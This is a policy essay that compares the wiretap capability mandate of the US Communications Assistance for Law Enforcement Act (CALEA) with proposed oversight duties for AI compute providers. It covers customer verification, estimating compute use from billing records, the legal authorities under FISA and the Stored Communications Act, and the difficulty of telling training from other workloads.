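# CALEA's capability mandate as a model for AI compute providers

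## What CALEA required and why it is compared with AI compute

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) is a United States federal law that requires telephone carriers to build and run their networks so that the police and the FBI can wiretap them. Congress enacted it on October 25, 1994, and it is codified in sections 1001 to 1010 of title 47 of the US Code. Permission to listen to a call comes from a court order or some other lawful authorization in a particular case, as it did before 1994, and not from CALEA. The act added a capability mandate, which is a duty to have the technical means ready beforehand and to keep them ready whether or not an order ever arrives.

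AI policy researchers have more recently proposed that companies that supply computing power for AI should have a duty to public authorities to know who their large customers are, keep records of very large computing jobs, and in some cases check or stop those jobs. CALEA does not cover these companies, but it is a useful comparison because Congress used it to make a whole industry of private intermediaries build a function for the government's use in advance, and the US now has some thirty years of experience with the result.

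### The problem of the early 1990s

Carriers had to help with wiretaps well before CALEA. Congress wrote in the act's long title that it aimed to "make clear a telecommunications carrier's duty to cooperate" in interception, which implies that the duty already existed. But even a willing carrier with a valid order could not deliver a suspect's calls if its switch could not single them out.

The Congressional Research Service (2009), in *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, explains the technical change by distinguishing two kinds of surveillance. A wiretap captures the content of a conversation. Pen registers capture only the numbers of outgoing calls, and trap-and-trace devices only those of incoming calls. Police need a court order for any of these, but a wiretap requires a stronger showing, including probable cause to believe that the person is committing one of a list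 of specific crimes. Content and numbers were easy to keep apart on analog lines. A digital network may instead break a conversation into packets, each holding part of the content and a header with its origin and destination, and send the packets separately. An agency with authority only for the numbers then faces a stream that contains both numbers and content. Voice calls had historically run over dedicated circuits, so this difficulty grew as packet switching spread to telephony.

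Forwarded and mobile calls raised a different problem. If a subscriber forwards calls, a tap on the original line does not capture them. If a mobile subscriber travels and another company takes over the call, the carrier that received the order no longer has access to it. Congress addressed the mobile case in section 103(d), which requires a carrier that loses access in this way to be able to tell the government which provider has taken over the call.

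In the early 1990s, the FBI argued to Congress that digital technology in the public telephone system was making surveillance steadily harder. The Congressional Research Service attributes this argument to the FBI, and its background account does not give the number of orders that had failed, so the size of the problem in 1994 is hard to judge from that account, though the mechanism is plausible. The telecommunications industry and privacy groups also raised concerns before the act passed. According to the Congressional Research Service, industry, privacy groups and law enforcement all agree that Congress did not intend CALEA to widen the authority to conduct surveillance.

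### The four duties in section 103(a)

The core of the act is a requirement that a carrier ensure its equipment, facilities and services "are capable of" four things.

The carrier must be able to isolate a subscriber's communications quickly and enable the government to intercept them "to the exclusion of any other communications". The requirement covers all wire and electronic communications the carrier handles for that subscriber within a service area. The government must be able to intercept them during transmission, or at a later time it accepts.

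The carrier must also be able to isolate call-identifying information, which Congress defined as dialing or signaling information that identifies the origin, direction, destination or termination of a communication. The agency must be able to get this information before, during or immediately after the call, in a form that lets it match the information to the call. The duty extends only to information that is "reasonably available to the carrier". If the government's authority is solely for a pen register or a trap-and-trace device, the carrier must leave out anything that discloses the subscriber's physical location, beyond what the telephone number reveals.

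The third duty is to hand over content and call-identifying information in a format that the government can transmit to a place away from the carrier's premises, using equipment or lines that the government procures. In an emergency, a carrier may instead let agents monitor on its premises if there is no other way to carry out the interception.

Under the fourth duty, the carrier must be able to assist unobtrusively and with minimal interference with any subscriber's service. It must also protect information about the government's interception, as well as the privacy and security of communications outside the authorization.

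These requirements do not specify which switch a carrier must buy or how to program it. A carrier that could only give the FBI an entire trunk line, with hundreds of unrelated conversations on it, would fail section 103(a) just as surely as a carrier that could deliver nothing. Congress made selectivity part of the required capability, and a comparable law for computing would have to define what selectivity means there.

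### Who did what

In CALEA, Congress specified the surveillance functions that carriers' systems had to support and let industry decide how to engineer them. Carriers bore the main responsibility, but because they bought their switches from manufacturers, section 106 also required manufacturers and providers of support services to make the necessary features available on a reasonably timely basis and "at a reasonable charge".

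Industry associations and standard-setting bodies wrote the technical standards. Under a safe harbor, a carrier that met a publicly available standard counted as compliant with section 103. The telephone industry's J-Standard of December 1997 served this purpose. The Attorney General had to consult the industry, users of telecommunications equipment, and state utility commissions.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, had no initial role in drafting standards. It could set requirements by rule if industry failed to issue a standard, or if a government agency or "any other person" believed a standard was deficient and petitioned for a better one. The FCC's rules had to meet section 103's requirements cost-effectively, protect communications the government was not authorized to intercept, keep down the cost to residential customers, encourage new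 technologies, and allow reasonable time for the transition. The FCC could also extend deadlines and, after consulting the Attorney General, exempt classes of carriers.

CALEA treats capability separately from capacity, which is the number of interceptions a network can support at once. Section 104 required the Attorney General to publish notices, after public comment, estimating how many simultaneous interceptions agencies would need within four years of enactment and what the maximum might be after that. A carrier then had 180 days to identify any systems that fell short. The Attorney General could agree to reimburse the cost of expanding them, and the carrier counted as compliant with the capacity notice until such an agreement was made. The Attorney General could also pay the reasonable costs of modifying equipment installed on or before January 1, 1995, for which Congress authorized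 $500 million.

The Attorney General delegated all of this to the FBI. When the FBI announced its capacity estimates for local, cellular and similar services in March 1998, the industry protested that carriers would have to accommodate thousands of simultaneous wiretaps, which it considered impractical and unnecessary. In December 1998 the FBI opened a further proceeding on paging, mobile satellite and other services, which was still pending in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service.

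As a last step, a judge could order a carrier to comply, but only after finding that law enforcement had no reasonably available alternative, and that compliance was reasonably achievable with available technology or would have been if the carrier had acted in time. The agency that wanted the capability therefore had considerable influence over the outcome but little power to dictate it. It had to publish its capacity needs, petition the FCC if it disliked the industry's standard, and persuade a court if a carrier refused to comply.

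### What a compute provider is

AI developers need large amounts of computing power, or "compute", to train a model, which means adjusting it on large quantities of data, and then to run it for users, which engineers call inference. A job of either kind is called a workload. The largest workloads run in data centers that house tens of thousands of AI accelerators, chips specialized for this work. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) call firms that supply these resources for developing and deploying AI "compute providers".

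Data centers are so expensive to build that many developers rent computing capacity instead. They usually do this through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies the machines and the customer chooses what software to run on them. The best-known providers are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Services that sell answers from a ready-made AI model differ from IaaS because the customer never controls the underlying machines, and Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition.

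Other developers own their computing power or have a close partnership with a company that does. Meta has kept most of its capacity for internal use, while OpenAI worked with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon and Google when Heim and colleagues wrote. Heim and colleagues' definition includes these arrangements so that a company cannot escape oversight by calling its usage internal. The telephone comparison fits less well here, because a carrier transmits other people's conversations, whereas a company that trains its own model in its own data center is both the provider and the customer.

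### Why compute looks like a point of oversight

The argument for involving compute providers starts from the physical nature of the hardware. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they occupy buildings and draw a great deal of power. They are quantifiable because one can count the chips and the operations they perform. They are also excludable, meaning that an owner can deny someone access, which is much harder to do with an algorithm or a dataset that people have already copied. Heim and colleagues add that only a small number of firms can support the most advanced AI work, that each typically serves several developers, and that the scale of a customer's usage separates the few workloads of interest from the ordinary ones. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, gives much the same reasons for the approach's appeal but warns of its constitutional difficulties.

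Researchers in this field look first to banking as a model. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recommended that the US government require compute providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. Heim and colleagues broadened the idea to four roles, in which providers would secure AI systems against theft, keep records of usage, verify customers and certain properties of their workloads, and in some cases enforce rules by restricting access. They also suggested that in many cases providers should hold their records internally and release them only under existing legal authority, such as a warrant. This is close to CALEA's structure, in which the capability is in place and separate law governs its use. The resemblance is limited, though, because providers already collect much of this information for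 billing and operations, whereas Congress required carriers to modify their networks.

The US government has taken some steps in this direction. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for providers to report when foreign customers trained certain large models, and in January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to implement this. Lu describes the proposed rule as requiring providers to report what they knew, but not to monitor proactively. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

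Three papers raise serious doubts about how far AI governance can rely on compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys policies that use hardware or compute controls and finds that they tend to assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it. *Beyond Training* (2026) relays Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models make the chokepoint partly obsolete, because anyone can download and run them without going through a handful of cloud companies. The paper itself concludes that intermediaries are necessary but insufficient, and that privacy objections are stronger for inference, where oversight may involve individual queries, than for training runs. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that monitoring the content of cloud activity at the required scale would be legally and commercially viable. These objections are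 stronger against oversight of everyday model use than against the narrower case for overseeing very large training runs, which still need a great deal of hardware under one operator's control.

### The question that the comparison raises

Nobody appears to have proposed CALEA by name as a model for compute providers, and the comparison is mainly analytical. Participants in the debate have drawn on other episodes. Lu uses the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple write software that would bypass an iPhone's security. In the dispute over controls built into AI chips, the usual reference is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in government access. NVIDIA, in *No Backdoors, No Kill Switches, No Spyware*, cites it as proof that built-in controls weaken security. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for a bill on verifying where chips are, rejects the parallel, arguing that companies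 would hold the location data and notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Both have a stake in the dispute, NVIDIA because it sells the chips. The iPhone and Clipper episodes concerned access to encrypted data. CALEA is a closer model for a standing duty on service providers, and it generally does not require carriers to decrypt what their customers have encrypted themselves.

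Senator Warner's Secure AI Act is a related but separate proposal. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, it would mandate federal access to certain advanced models. That duty would fall on the companies that provide the models, not on compute providers as such.

The question is whether a government could require compute providers to maintain certain oversight capabilities while separate law determines who may call on them, in which cases and on what showing. These capabilities would be means of identifying customers, or of recording, checking or stopping workloads, for a public authority's purposes. CALEA does not settle this question for compute, if only because Congress excluded "information services", a category that includes storing and processing information via telecommunications.

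Some of the requirements in section 103(a) have fairly close analogues in AI compute. Isolating one subscriber's calls corresponds to isolating one customer's workloads, and call-identifying information corresponds to a record of who ran a job, when, and how much computing it used. The duty to protect everyone else's communications corresponds to keeping other customers' code and data confidential.

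Other parts of the comparison fit badly. A wiretap order names a target before the carrier does anything, but an authority worried about dangerous AI development may not know which customer to ask about, and searching for suspicious workloads means examining many unsuspected customers. CALEA also has no equivalent to stopping a workload, because a wiretap is supposed to leave the call undisturbed. And in 1994 the law on when the government could wiretap already existed, so Congress could limit CALEA to the technical capability. For several of the functions that researchers want from compute providers, legislators would have to write both the capability requirement and the law on when the government could use it.

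## The difference between having a capability and being allowed to use it

A lawful wiretap in the United States depends on three sets of rules. The surveillance statutes set out when the government may intercept communications and what it must show beforehand. Sections 2518 and 3124 of title 18 of the US Code require a carrier to help once an order exists. CALEA requires the carrier's equipment to be capable of the interception, but the carrier may not use that capability without an order.

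A capability is a property of a system, such as a telephone switch's ability to single out one subscriber's calls. Authority is a legal permission, usually limited to a target, a type of information and a period. The FBI accepted this distinction when it asked for CALEA. *Privacy and Law Enforcement in the Digital Age* (Sobel, 2001) quotes the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, telling Congress that the aim was to "maintain technological capabilities commensurate with existing statutory authority". Congress wrote the distinction into the law. Three of the four duties in section 103(a) concern access "pursuant to a court order or other lawful authorization", and the other covers only "authorized" interceptions.

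### What each authority requires

The phrase "other lawful authorization" is open-ended, so the same interception function can serve several legal authorities that differ greatly in what the government must show. Sobel describes the two authorities for criminal investigations. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the two main ones for intelligence work, both from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA).

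| Authority | What the government obtains | What it must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap order under Title III of a 1968 crime act | Content of communications | Probable cause that someone is committing a particular crime, that the tap will pick up communications about it, and that the line has a link to the suspect or the crime | A judge |
| Pen-register or trap-and-trace order | Numbers of outgoing or incoming calls | A certification that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation | A judge, relying on the certification |
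| FISA Title I order | Communications, for foreign intelligence | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and is using or about to use the line or place | The FISA Court, which hears the government in secret |
| FISA section 702 (lapsed in June 2026) | Communications of foreigners believed to be abroad | Procedures for choosing targets and handling the data, which the government submits each year | The FISA Court approves the program, and agencies choose the targets |

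The content of calls gets more protection than the numbers dialed because courts have held that people can reasonably expect privacy in what they say on the telephone. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, does not protect the numbers. FISA uses a different test because a foreign agent may be of interest without committing a crime. But Elizabeth Goitein told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a US citizen or permanent resident counts as an "agent of a foreign power" only if potentially involved in crimes such as espionage, sabotage or terrorism (*Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, 2026).

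Section 702 surveillance differs most from an ordinary wiretap. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) calls its authorization "programmatic" because the court approves a year of surveillance within set parameters without ruling on individual targets.

Keeping capability and authority apart also requires equipment that can separate the kinds of information the law treats differently. This was difficult with data packets, which carry addresses and content together. In its 1999 order on CALEA, the FCC required carriers to deliver whole packets even to an agency that had authority only for the addresses, and relied on the agency to respect the limit. It took the same approach to the digits that callers press after a call connects. Some of those digits are a second telephone number, but others are a bank account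 number or a prescription code, and carriers could not tell them apart. Sobel, writing from the side of the privacy groups that sued, argues that the police would get content by meeting the legal standard meant for numbers. In August 2000 the federal appeals court in Washington set aside the rule on dialed digits but left the packet rule in place. A compute provider that could answer a question about usage only by handing over a customer's full activity logs would create the same problem.

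### One wiretap from order to delivery

Suppose detectives suspect a man of selling drugs by telephone. A prosecutor applies to a judge under Title III, with sworn evidence for each required finding. The application must also explain why ordinary methods have failed or would not work, because Congress meant wiretapping to be a last resort. If the judge agrees, the order specifies the line, the offense and a period of at most thirty days, which the judge may extend. It also directs the carrier to help.

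The police then take the order to the carrier, because they may not switch the tap on themselves. Under section 105 of CALEA, an interception within a carrier's switching premises requires both lawful authorization and "the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier". An employee checks the order and enters the suspect's number. FCC rules also require the carrier to record which number it tapped, when the tap began, who presented the order, who signed it and which employee was in charge. (For part of 2025 the FCC read section 105 as a broader duty to secure networks.)

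From then on, the switch copies only the man's calls and their signaling data, and sends both over a line the police have obtained. Agents listen from their own office and must try to avoid recording conversations unrelated to the offense. When the order expires, the carrier ends the tap, but the function stays in the switch, ready for the next order.

The carrier's employee can check whether the order looks valid and names the right line, but not whether the evidence behind it was good enough. The requirement still matters because someone outside the investigating agency has to act, and leaves a record, each time a tap begins.

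### The same steps for a question about compute

A statute could let a public authority ask a compute provider whether a particular customer has used more than a set amount of computing this quarter, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). The United States has no such statute, and the design below only illustrates how CALEA's pattern could carry over.

The request would come from a designated office, perhaps in the Department of Commerce, which proposed the 2024 reporting rule. A pen-register order is a better model for the request than a wiretap order, because the answer would reveal how much the customer had computed but not what it had computed. The office would name the customer, the quarter and the threshold, and certify to a judge that the answer was relevant to a purpose listed in the statute. Legislators who considered usage totals commercially sensitive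 could require more than this certification, such as specific facts suggesting that the customer had concealed a large training run.

A designated employee at the provider would check that the demand was genuine and covered one customer and one quarter. The employee would add up the metering records for every account known to belong to that customer, estimate the FLOP from the chips and hours used, and compare the result with the threshold. The authority would have no connection to the metering system, just as the police cannot start a wiretap themselves.

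The provider would answer only yes, no, or uncertain if the estimate was too close to the threshold to call. It would not hand over the exact total or the customer's code and data. If the answer was yes, the authority could seek more detailed records on a stronger showing, but it would need a warrant for content.

Both sides would log the demand, the official who signed it, the employee who ran the calculation, the records used and the answer, so that an inspector could compare the two logs. The logs would also need to show how many questions the office asked, because an office that could change the threshold between questions could halve the range of possible totals with each answer. Ten answers would narrow the range about a thousandfold (2^10 = 1,024). Fixing the threshold in the statute would prevent this.

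The design works tolerably when the authority already has a reason to ask about a particular customer. Proposals such as Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme would cover every customer above a certain amount of compute. If the authority asks which customers exceeded the threshold, the provider has to run the calculation on all of them, and a judge has no particular customer to make a finding about.

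Section 702 is closer to a compute threshold than a wiretap is, because the court reviews the rules rather than each case. But agencies using section 702 must still target particular people by email address or telephone number, while a compute threshold would not select anyone individually. This is worse for privacy, because it covers customers who have given no cause for suspicion, but it also leaves officials less room to single out a company they dislike.

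### Four duties that CALEA does not bundle together

A law on compute could require providers to keep records, to report without being asked, to intervene, or to be able to answer government requests. CALEA's capability requirements are a precedent mainly for the last of these.

Such a duty stays dormant until a valid demand arrives. Without one, a demand can obtain only what a company already has. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that when a grand jury subpoenaed Signal in October 2026, the messaging service could supply only an account's creation time and last connection date. A capability mandate would have required Signal to be able to supply whatever information the legislature had specified.

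CALEA requires carriers to be able to intercept calls as they happen, not to store past conversations. The compute question covers a past quarter, so a provider can answer it only if it has kept the metering data. In practice, a duty to answer such questions would also require providers to keep records on every customer who might later be the subject of one. Usage totals reveal far less than recorded calls, but they could still disclose a company's research plans to anyone who obtained them.

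When a provider must report customer information without being asked, there is no request for a judge or official to review, so no one decides whether a particular customer's information should be disclosed. The statute or regulation has to make that decision in advance for all customers. In 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a duty of this kind for foreign customers' training runs. Section 103 of CALEA, by contrast, does not require a carrier to tell the police about a suspicious subscriber on its own initiative.

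CALEA has no equivalent to stopping or slowing a customer's workload. A mistaken stop can immediately halt a company's work, which is a different harm from the loss of privacy caused by mistakenly disclosing information about the workload. A duty to stop or slow workloads would therefore need its own rules on evidence, notice and appeal, and the wiretap statutes offer little guidance for writing them.

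### What existing law already reaches

Investigators can pursue some of these questions under existing law. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 (chapter 121 of title 18) allows them to obtain information from companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, which describes much of IaaS. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name and address, session times, types of service and means of payment. For other records, probably including detailed metering data, investigators generally need a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. They ordinarily get a warrant for content that a customer stores.

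So a prosecutor investigating export fraud could already ask a cloud company how much computing a suspect had used. A regulator who only wanted to know who was training large models would find it much harder to get records, because training a large model is not a crime. The act also generally bars a provider that serves the public from volunteering customer records to the government, except in emergencies and a few other cases. Customers can sue over improper disclosures. Requiring providers to report without being asked would therefore take legislation that clearly overrides this ban. The act does not protect a developer's use of its own private data center in the same way, because no public customer is involved, so investigators can use an ordinary subpoena for those business records.

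Section 702, a foreign-intelligence authority, allows the government to direct an "electronic communication service provider" to assist. Even before 2024, that term included public computer storage and processing services. However, ZwillGen, a law firm, infers from the published decisions that the FISA courts excluded companies with access to the machines that stored communications but no direct access to the communications themselves.

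In April 2024 Congress overrode that reading through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The act added any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or could, and exempted places such as homes and restaurants. The government has kept secret what kind of company prompted the change. The Record reported that observers widely believe it was cloud computing data centers, and the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, notes that the New York Times also identified data centers.

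Attorney General Garland (2024) called the amendment narrow and technical. In an accompanying letter, the Justice Department promised to apply the new wording only to the type of company in the court case, and to report to Congress every six months on its use. The Brennan Center objects that the wording is deliberately broad, so that nobody could infer which type of company the government had in mind. The promise is not part of the statute, and a later attorney general could take a different view. The amendment matters for compute because it may cover a company that only houses other people's servers. But it does not create a general power to ask about AI training, because the targets must be foreigners abroad, the purpose must be foreign intelligence, and a usage total is not obviously a communication.

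Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, through an automatic repeal. Surveillance under it has continued because the FISA Court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March 2026, and orders issued before the repeal remain valid until they expire. The Brennan Center gives the expiry date as March 17, 2027. Until then, companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

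The House voted 235 to 191 in April to extend Section 702 to 2029, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* recounts. By mid-November 2026 lawmakers had not settled whether to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill. If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need a separate FISA Title I order for each target once the certification expires. Any technical arrangements companies have made to deliver data would remain, but agencies would have to meet a stricter test to use them.

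### Whether a capability invites wider use

Privacy advocates worry that a capability built for one purpose will later serve others. Sobel describes CALEA as requiring a "trap door" in the telephone network, to which the police hold a key. The standard reply is that using the capability requires separate authorization, so what the government can lawfully learn depends on the surveillance statutes and the courts, whatever the equipment can do.

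Surveillance law became looser in important respects after 1994. Following the September 11, 2001, attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act one day after its introduction, amending more than a dozen statutes. President George W. Bush also authorized secret programs, one of which collected, without FISA orders, the content of communications between suspected foreign terrorists and Americans. Goitein calls this a clear violation of FISA, while the administration claimed authority under other legal theories.

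Journalists exposed the program in 2005, and the administration turned to the FISA Court. In January 2007 the court let the government decide for itself whether there was probable cause to link someone to a terrorist group, but in May it required the government to get court approval for each target. The administration then asked Congress for a looser rule. Congress passed a temporary law that August and section 702 in 2008.

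Use of the new authority also grew. Section 702 had 89,138 targets in 2013, 291,824 in 2024 and 349,823 in 2025. The 2024 act extended Section 702 to cover the international drug trade and allowed agencies to search the collected data when vetting foreigners who want to travel to the United States.

This history shows that authority expanded, but not that CALEA caused the expansion. Most section 702 collection comes from online service providers, and CALEA excludes many of their services as information services. A government can evidently widen its access without first making companies build a capability, and the political shock of 2001 explains more of the change than the design of telephone switches. The objection is stronger when applied to data that a government has already collected. Section 702 prohibits targeting Americans, but the government still collects their messages with foreigners,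 and the FBI and other agencies later search those messages without a warrant. From 2018 to 2024 the law required the FBI to get a warrant before viewing such data in some criminal investigations, but according to Goitein, the FBI never complied.

The evidence on the reply is also mixed. Authorization had an effect in 2007, when the FISA Court insisted on approving each target, and again when the courts read the definition of a provider narrowly. Both times, the government had to go to Congress for a new law. Tighter rules also coincided with a fall in the FBI's searches for Americans' data, from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, though the number rose to 7,413 in 2025. Some searches may not have been logged, which would make these counts too low and the rules hard to enforce. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* refers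 to media reports of an undisclosed ruling that criticized agencies for using filter tools to search for Americans without logging the searches.

The searches took place in the agencies' own databases, so no one at a company had to act first. Under section 105, by contrast, a carrier's employee has to start each interception. A compute law that left usage records with the provider and required an employee to run each query would have the same check, and inspectors could compare the provider's log with the agency's. A law that sent every large customer's records to a government database would lack that check, whatever rules it set for searching the database.

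Neither design would stop a later legislature from lowering the threshold or adding purposes, and such an amendment would be easy once the query system existed. An expiry date on the authority to query would at least require legislators to vote again to keep it. Section 702, unlike most surveillance authorities, had an expiry date, and Congress let it lapse in 2026.

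## What compute providers can already record and measure

The usage query in the previous section assumed that a compute provider can tell which accounts belong to one customer and convert its metering records into FLOP, without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that providers could probably infer a workload's type and the amount of compute it used from information they already had, and that the necessary data was largely non-confidential. They drew on six interviews with commercial providers and on the privacy policies of large and small companies. These sources are good evidence of which records exist but weaker evidence of how accurate the inferences would be, because Heim and colleagues ran no tests of their own and the experiments most relevant to AI training came later, in 2026.

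### The records

The table follows Heim and colleagues' account of what providers collect. A cluster here is a group of linked machines, each usually containing several AI chips.

| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can customers distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses, login times | Yes | Yes, they can falsify much of it |
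| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, in the same way |
| Contents of the workload | Code, training data, model settings | No, providers generally cannot inspect or keep it | Not applicable |

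A compute law with CALEA's limit to "reasonably available" information would cover billing records and probably cluster measurements, but not the contents of a workload. Measurements and contents are less separate than they appear in the table, since Heim and colleagues acknowledge that detailed measurements from a machine could reveal something about the data it is processing.

### Verifying who the customer is

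The proposal for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on compute grew out of a gap in export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. When Egan and Heim wrote *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* in 2023, US cloud companies did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI compute. Microsoft had already suggested adopting the KYC approach that banks use.

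Egan and Heim preferred identity checks to a ban on renting chips to Chinese customers. They argued that a ban would lose US companies business and encourage China to build its own capacity, whereas a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time. They recommended that government and industry agree on a threshold, measured in total operations, and revise it as training methods became more efficient. Above the threshold, providers would gather identity information, look for fraud, keep records, and report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The Department of Commerce would develop the expertise to run the scheme, and the United States would press other countries to adopt compatible rules.

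According to Heim and colleagues, providers can draw on government-issued identification, tax identifiers, login locations, and the type and language of users' devices, as well as names and payment details. A provider can compare these details with each other and with public registers to judge whether the customer exists and whether the person opening the account represents it. Rigorous checks would be expensive and intrusive for ordinary customers, so Heim and colleagues would reserve them for the few with access to enough hardware to train a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of current capability. Banks already run similar checks, called "enhanced due diligence", on high-risk clients. They look for the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls the client, and sometimes commission an intelligence report. Training a frontier model costs tens of millions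 of dollars or more, so a thorough check would add little to the price.

Resellers and shell companies make it harder to identify who is behind an account. If a reseller rents chips in bulk and sublets them, the provider's customer is the reseller, and only the reseller knows who is using the machines. A shell company may have genuine registration documents and a bank account while its owner stays hidden. In both cases the provider has verified a real name, but that name is of little use to an authority. Rules can require resellers to run their own checks, as the Department of Commerce proposed in 2024 for foreign resellers, but the provider then depends on the reseller's honesty.

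KYC also suits some products better than others. *Beyond Training* points out that a customer who commits to a long job on a large cluster is easy to identify, whereas companies that sell answers from a finished model receive huge numbers of small requests, many generated by other programs.

A verified identity is useful for enforcing sanctions, finding the responsible company after an accident, and adding up a customer's usage across several accounts. But it is not evidence of what the customer is making. The best-known AI companies would pass any identity check, and they are also the most likely to train a model with dangerous capabilities.

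### Estimating how much computing a customer used

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating the number of operations a customer has run. The simplest method needs only billing records and two assumptions:

total FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% in large training runs, partly because chips wait for data and for one another.

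Executive Order 14110 set the threshold at which developers had to report a training run at 10^26 FLOP. If each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at a steady 40% utilization without interruption, it performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A run at the threshold then needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 20,000 such chips would finish in about 145 days.

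The result changes in proportion to the assumed peak. The next table repeats the calculation for an older chip (NVIDIA's A100) and a newer one. The A100's peak for 16-bit numbers comes from NVIDIA, as cited in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). The newer chip's peak is a round number chosen for illustration.

| Chip | Assumed peak (FLOP per second) | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization | Days on 20,000 chips |
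|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit numbers | 3.12 × 10^14 | 223 million | 464 |
| Chip in the example above | 10^15 | 69 million | 145 |
| Newer chip | 2.5 × 10^15 | 28 million | 58 |

But a chip's peak depends on the number format and the circuits used. The A100 can perform 19.5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers with its general-purpose circuits and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers with its specialized ones, a 32-fold difference. A bill for chip-hours doesn't show which format the customer used. Published estimates vary for reasons like this. Heim and colleagues calculate that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilization, which implies a peak of roughly 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. With a peak of 10^15, about 38,000 chips would be enough.

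A provider answering an official question would start from the customer's chip-hours and calculate whether the customer could have passed 10^26 FLOP. At 100% utilization, chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second need about 28 million chip-hours to reach that total, so the provider could answer "no" for any customer that used less. (If the chips are twice as fast in a lower-precision format, the figure falls to 14 million.) At 69 million chip-hours, the customer would have passed 10^26 FLOP only if utilization was above 40%, so the provider may have to answer "uncertain".

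Measurements from the machines can narrow the range. Chips contain counters for the instructions they execute, and a provider can also monitor how much data moves through a chip's memory and between machines. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that current commercial chips have no tamper-evident usage counters, and that anyone with privileged control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the readings. In an ordinary cloud rental, the provider has that control, not the customer, so an honest provider can mostly rely on its own readings. But an AI company that trains in its own data center controls the readings that an authority would use to check it.

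A power meter outside the company's control would be harder to falsify, but it gives only a loose measure of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham worked out how much hidden computing such a meter would fail to exclude if the operator were dishonest. The energy cost of an operation varies with the number format, the values involved, the chip's voltage and the location of the data. An inspector therefore has to accept any energy total that the declared work could explain at its most expensive. If the declared work really ran cheaply, the difference is energy that could have powered something else:

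largest hidden computation = unexplained energy ÷ lowest possible energy per operation

The machine time left over from the declared work sets a second limit on hidden work. On A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16 times everything the machine could have computed in its declared format during the whole period. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a faster format. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, but a schedule the researchers constructed still hid at least 0.41 of capacity. With the strictest additional checks, which included rerunning the declared work, the bound fell to 0.059. Billing records are much better evidence for a cloud customer, but an inspector may have no independent bill for a company that uses its own chips.

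A compute total helps indicate danger because, as Heim and colleagues argue, new capabilities are likely to appear first in models trained with a great deal of compute. But the total is only an upper limit on the size of any single job. The bill looks the same whether a customer uses 69 million chip-hours on one enormous model, hundreds of small experiments, a popular chatbot or a climate simulation.

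### Telling training from other work

Workload classification is meant to separate these cases. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed classification that is reliable and preserves customers' privacy as an unsolved problem.

During inference, a model passes data forward through its layers to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each of the model's parameters and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The parameters are then updated. In a large run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Heim and colleagues therefore expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at fairly constant utilization, with regular traffic between machines and little traffic with the outside world.

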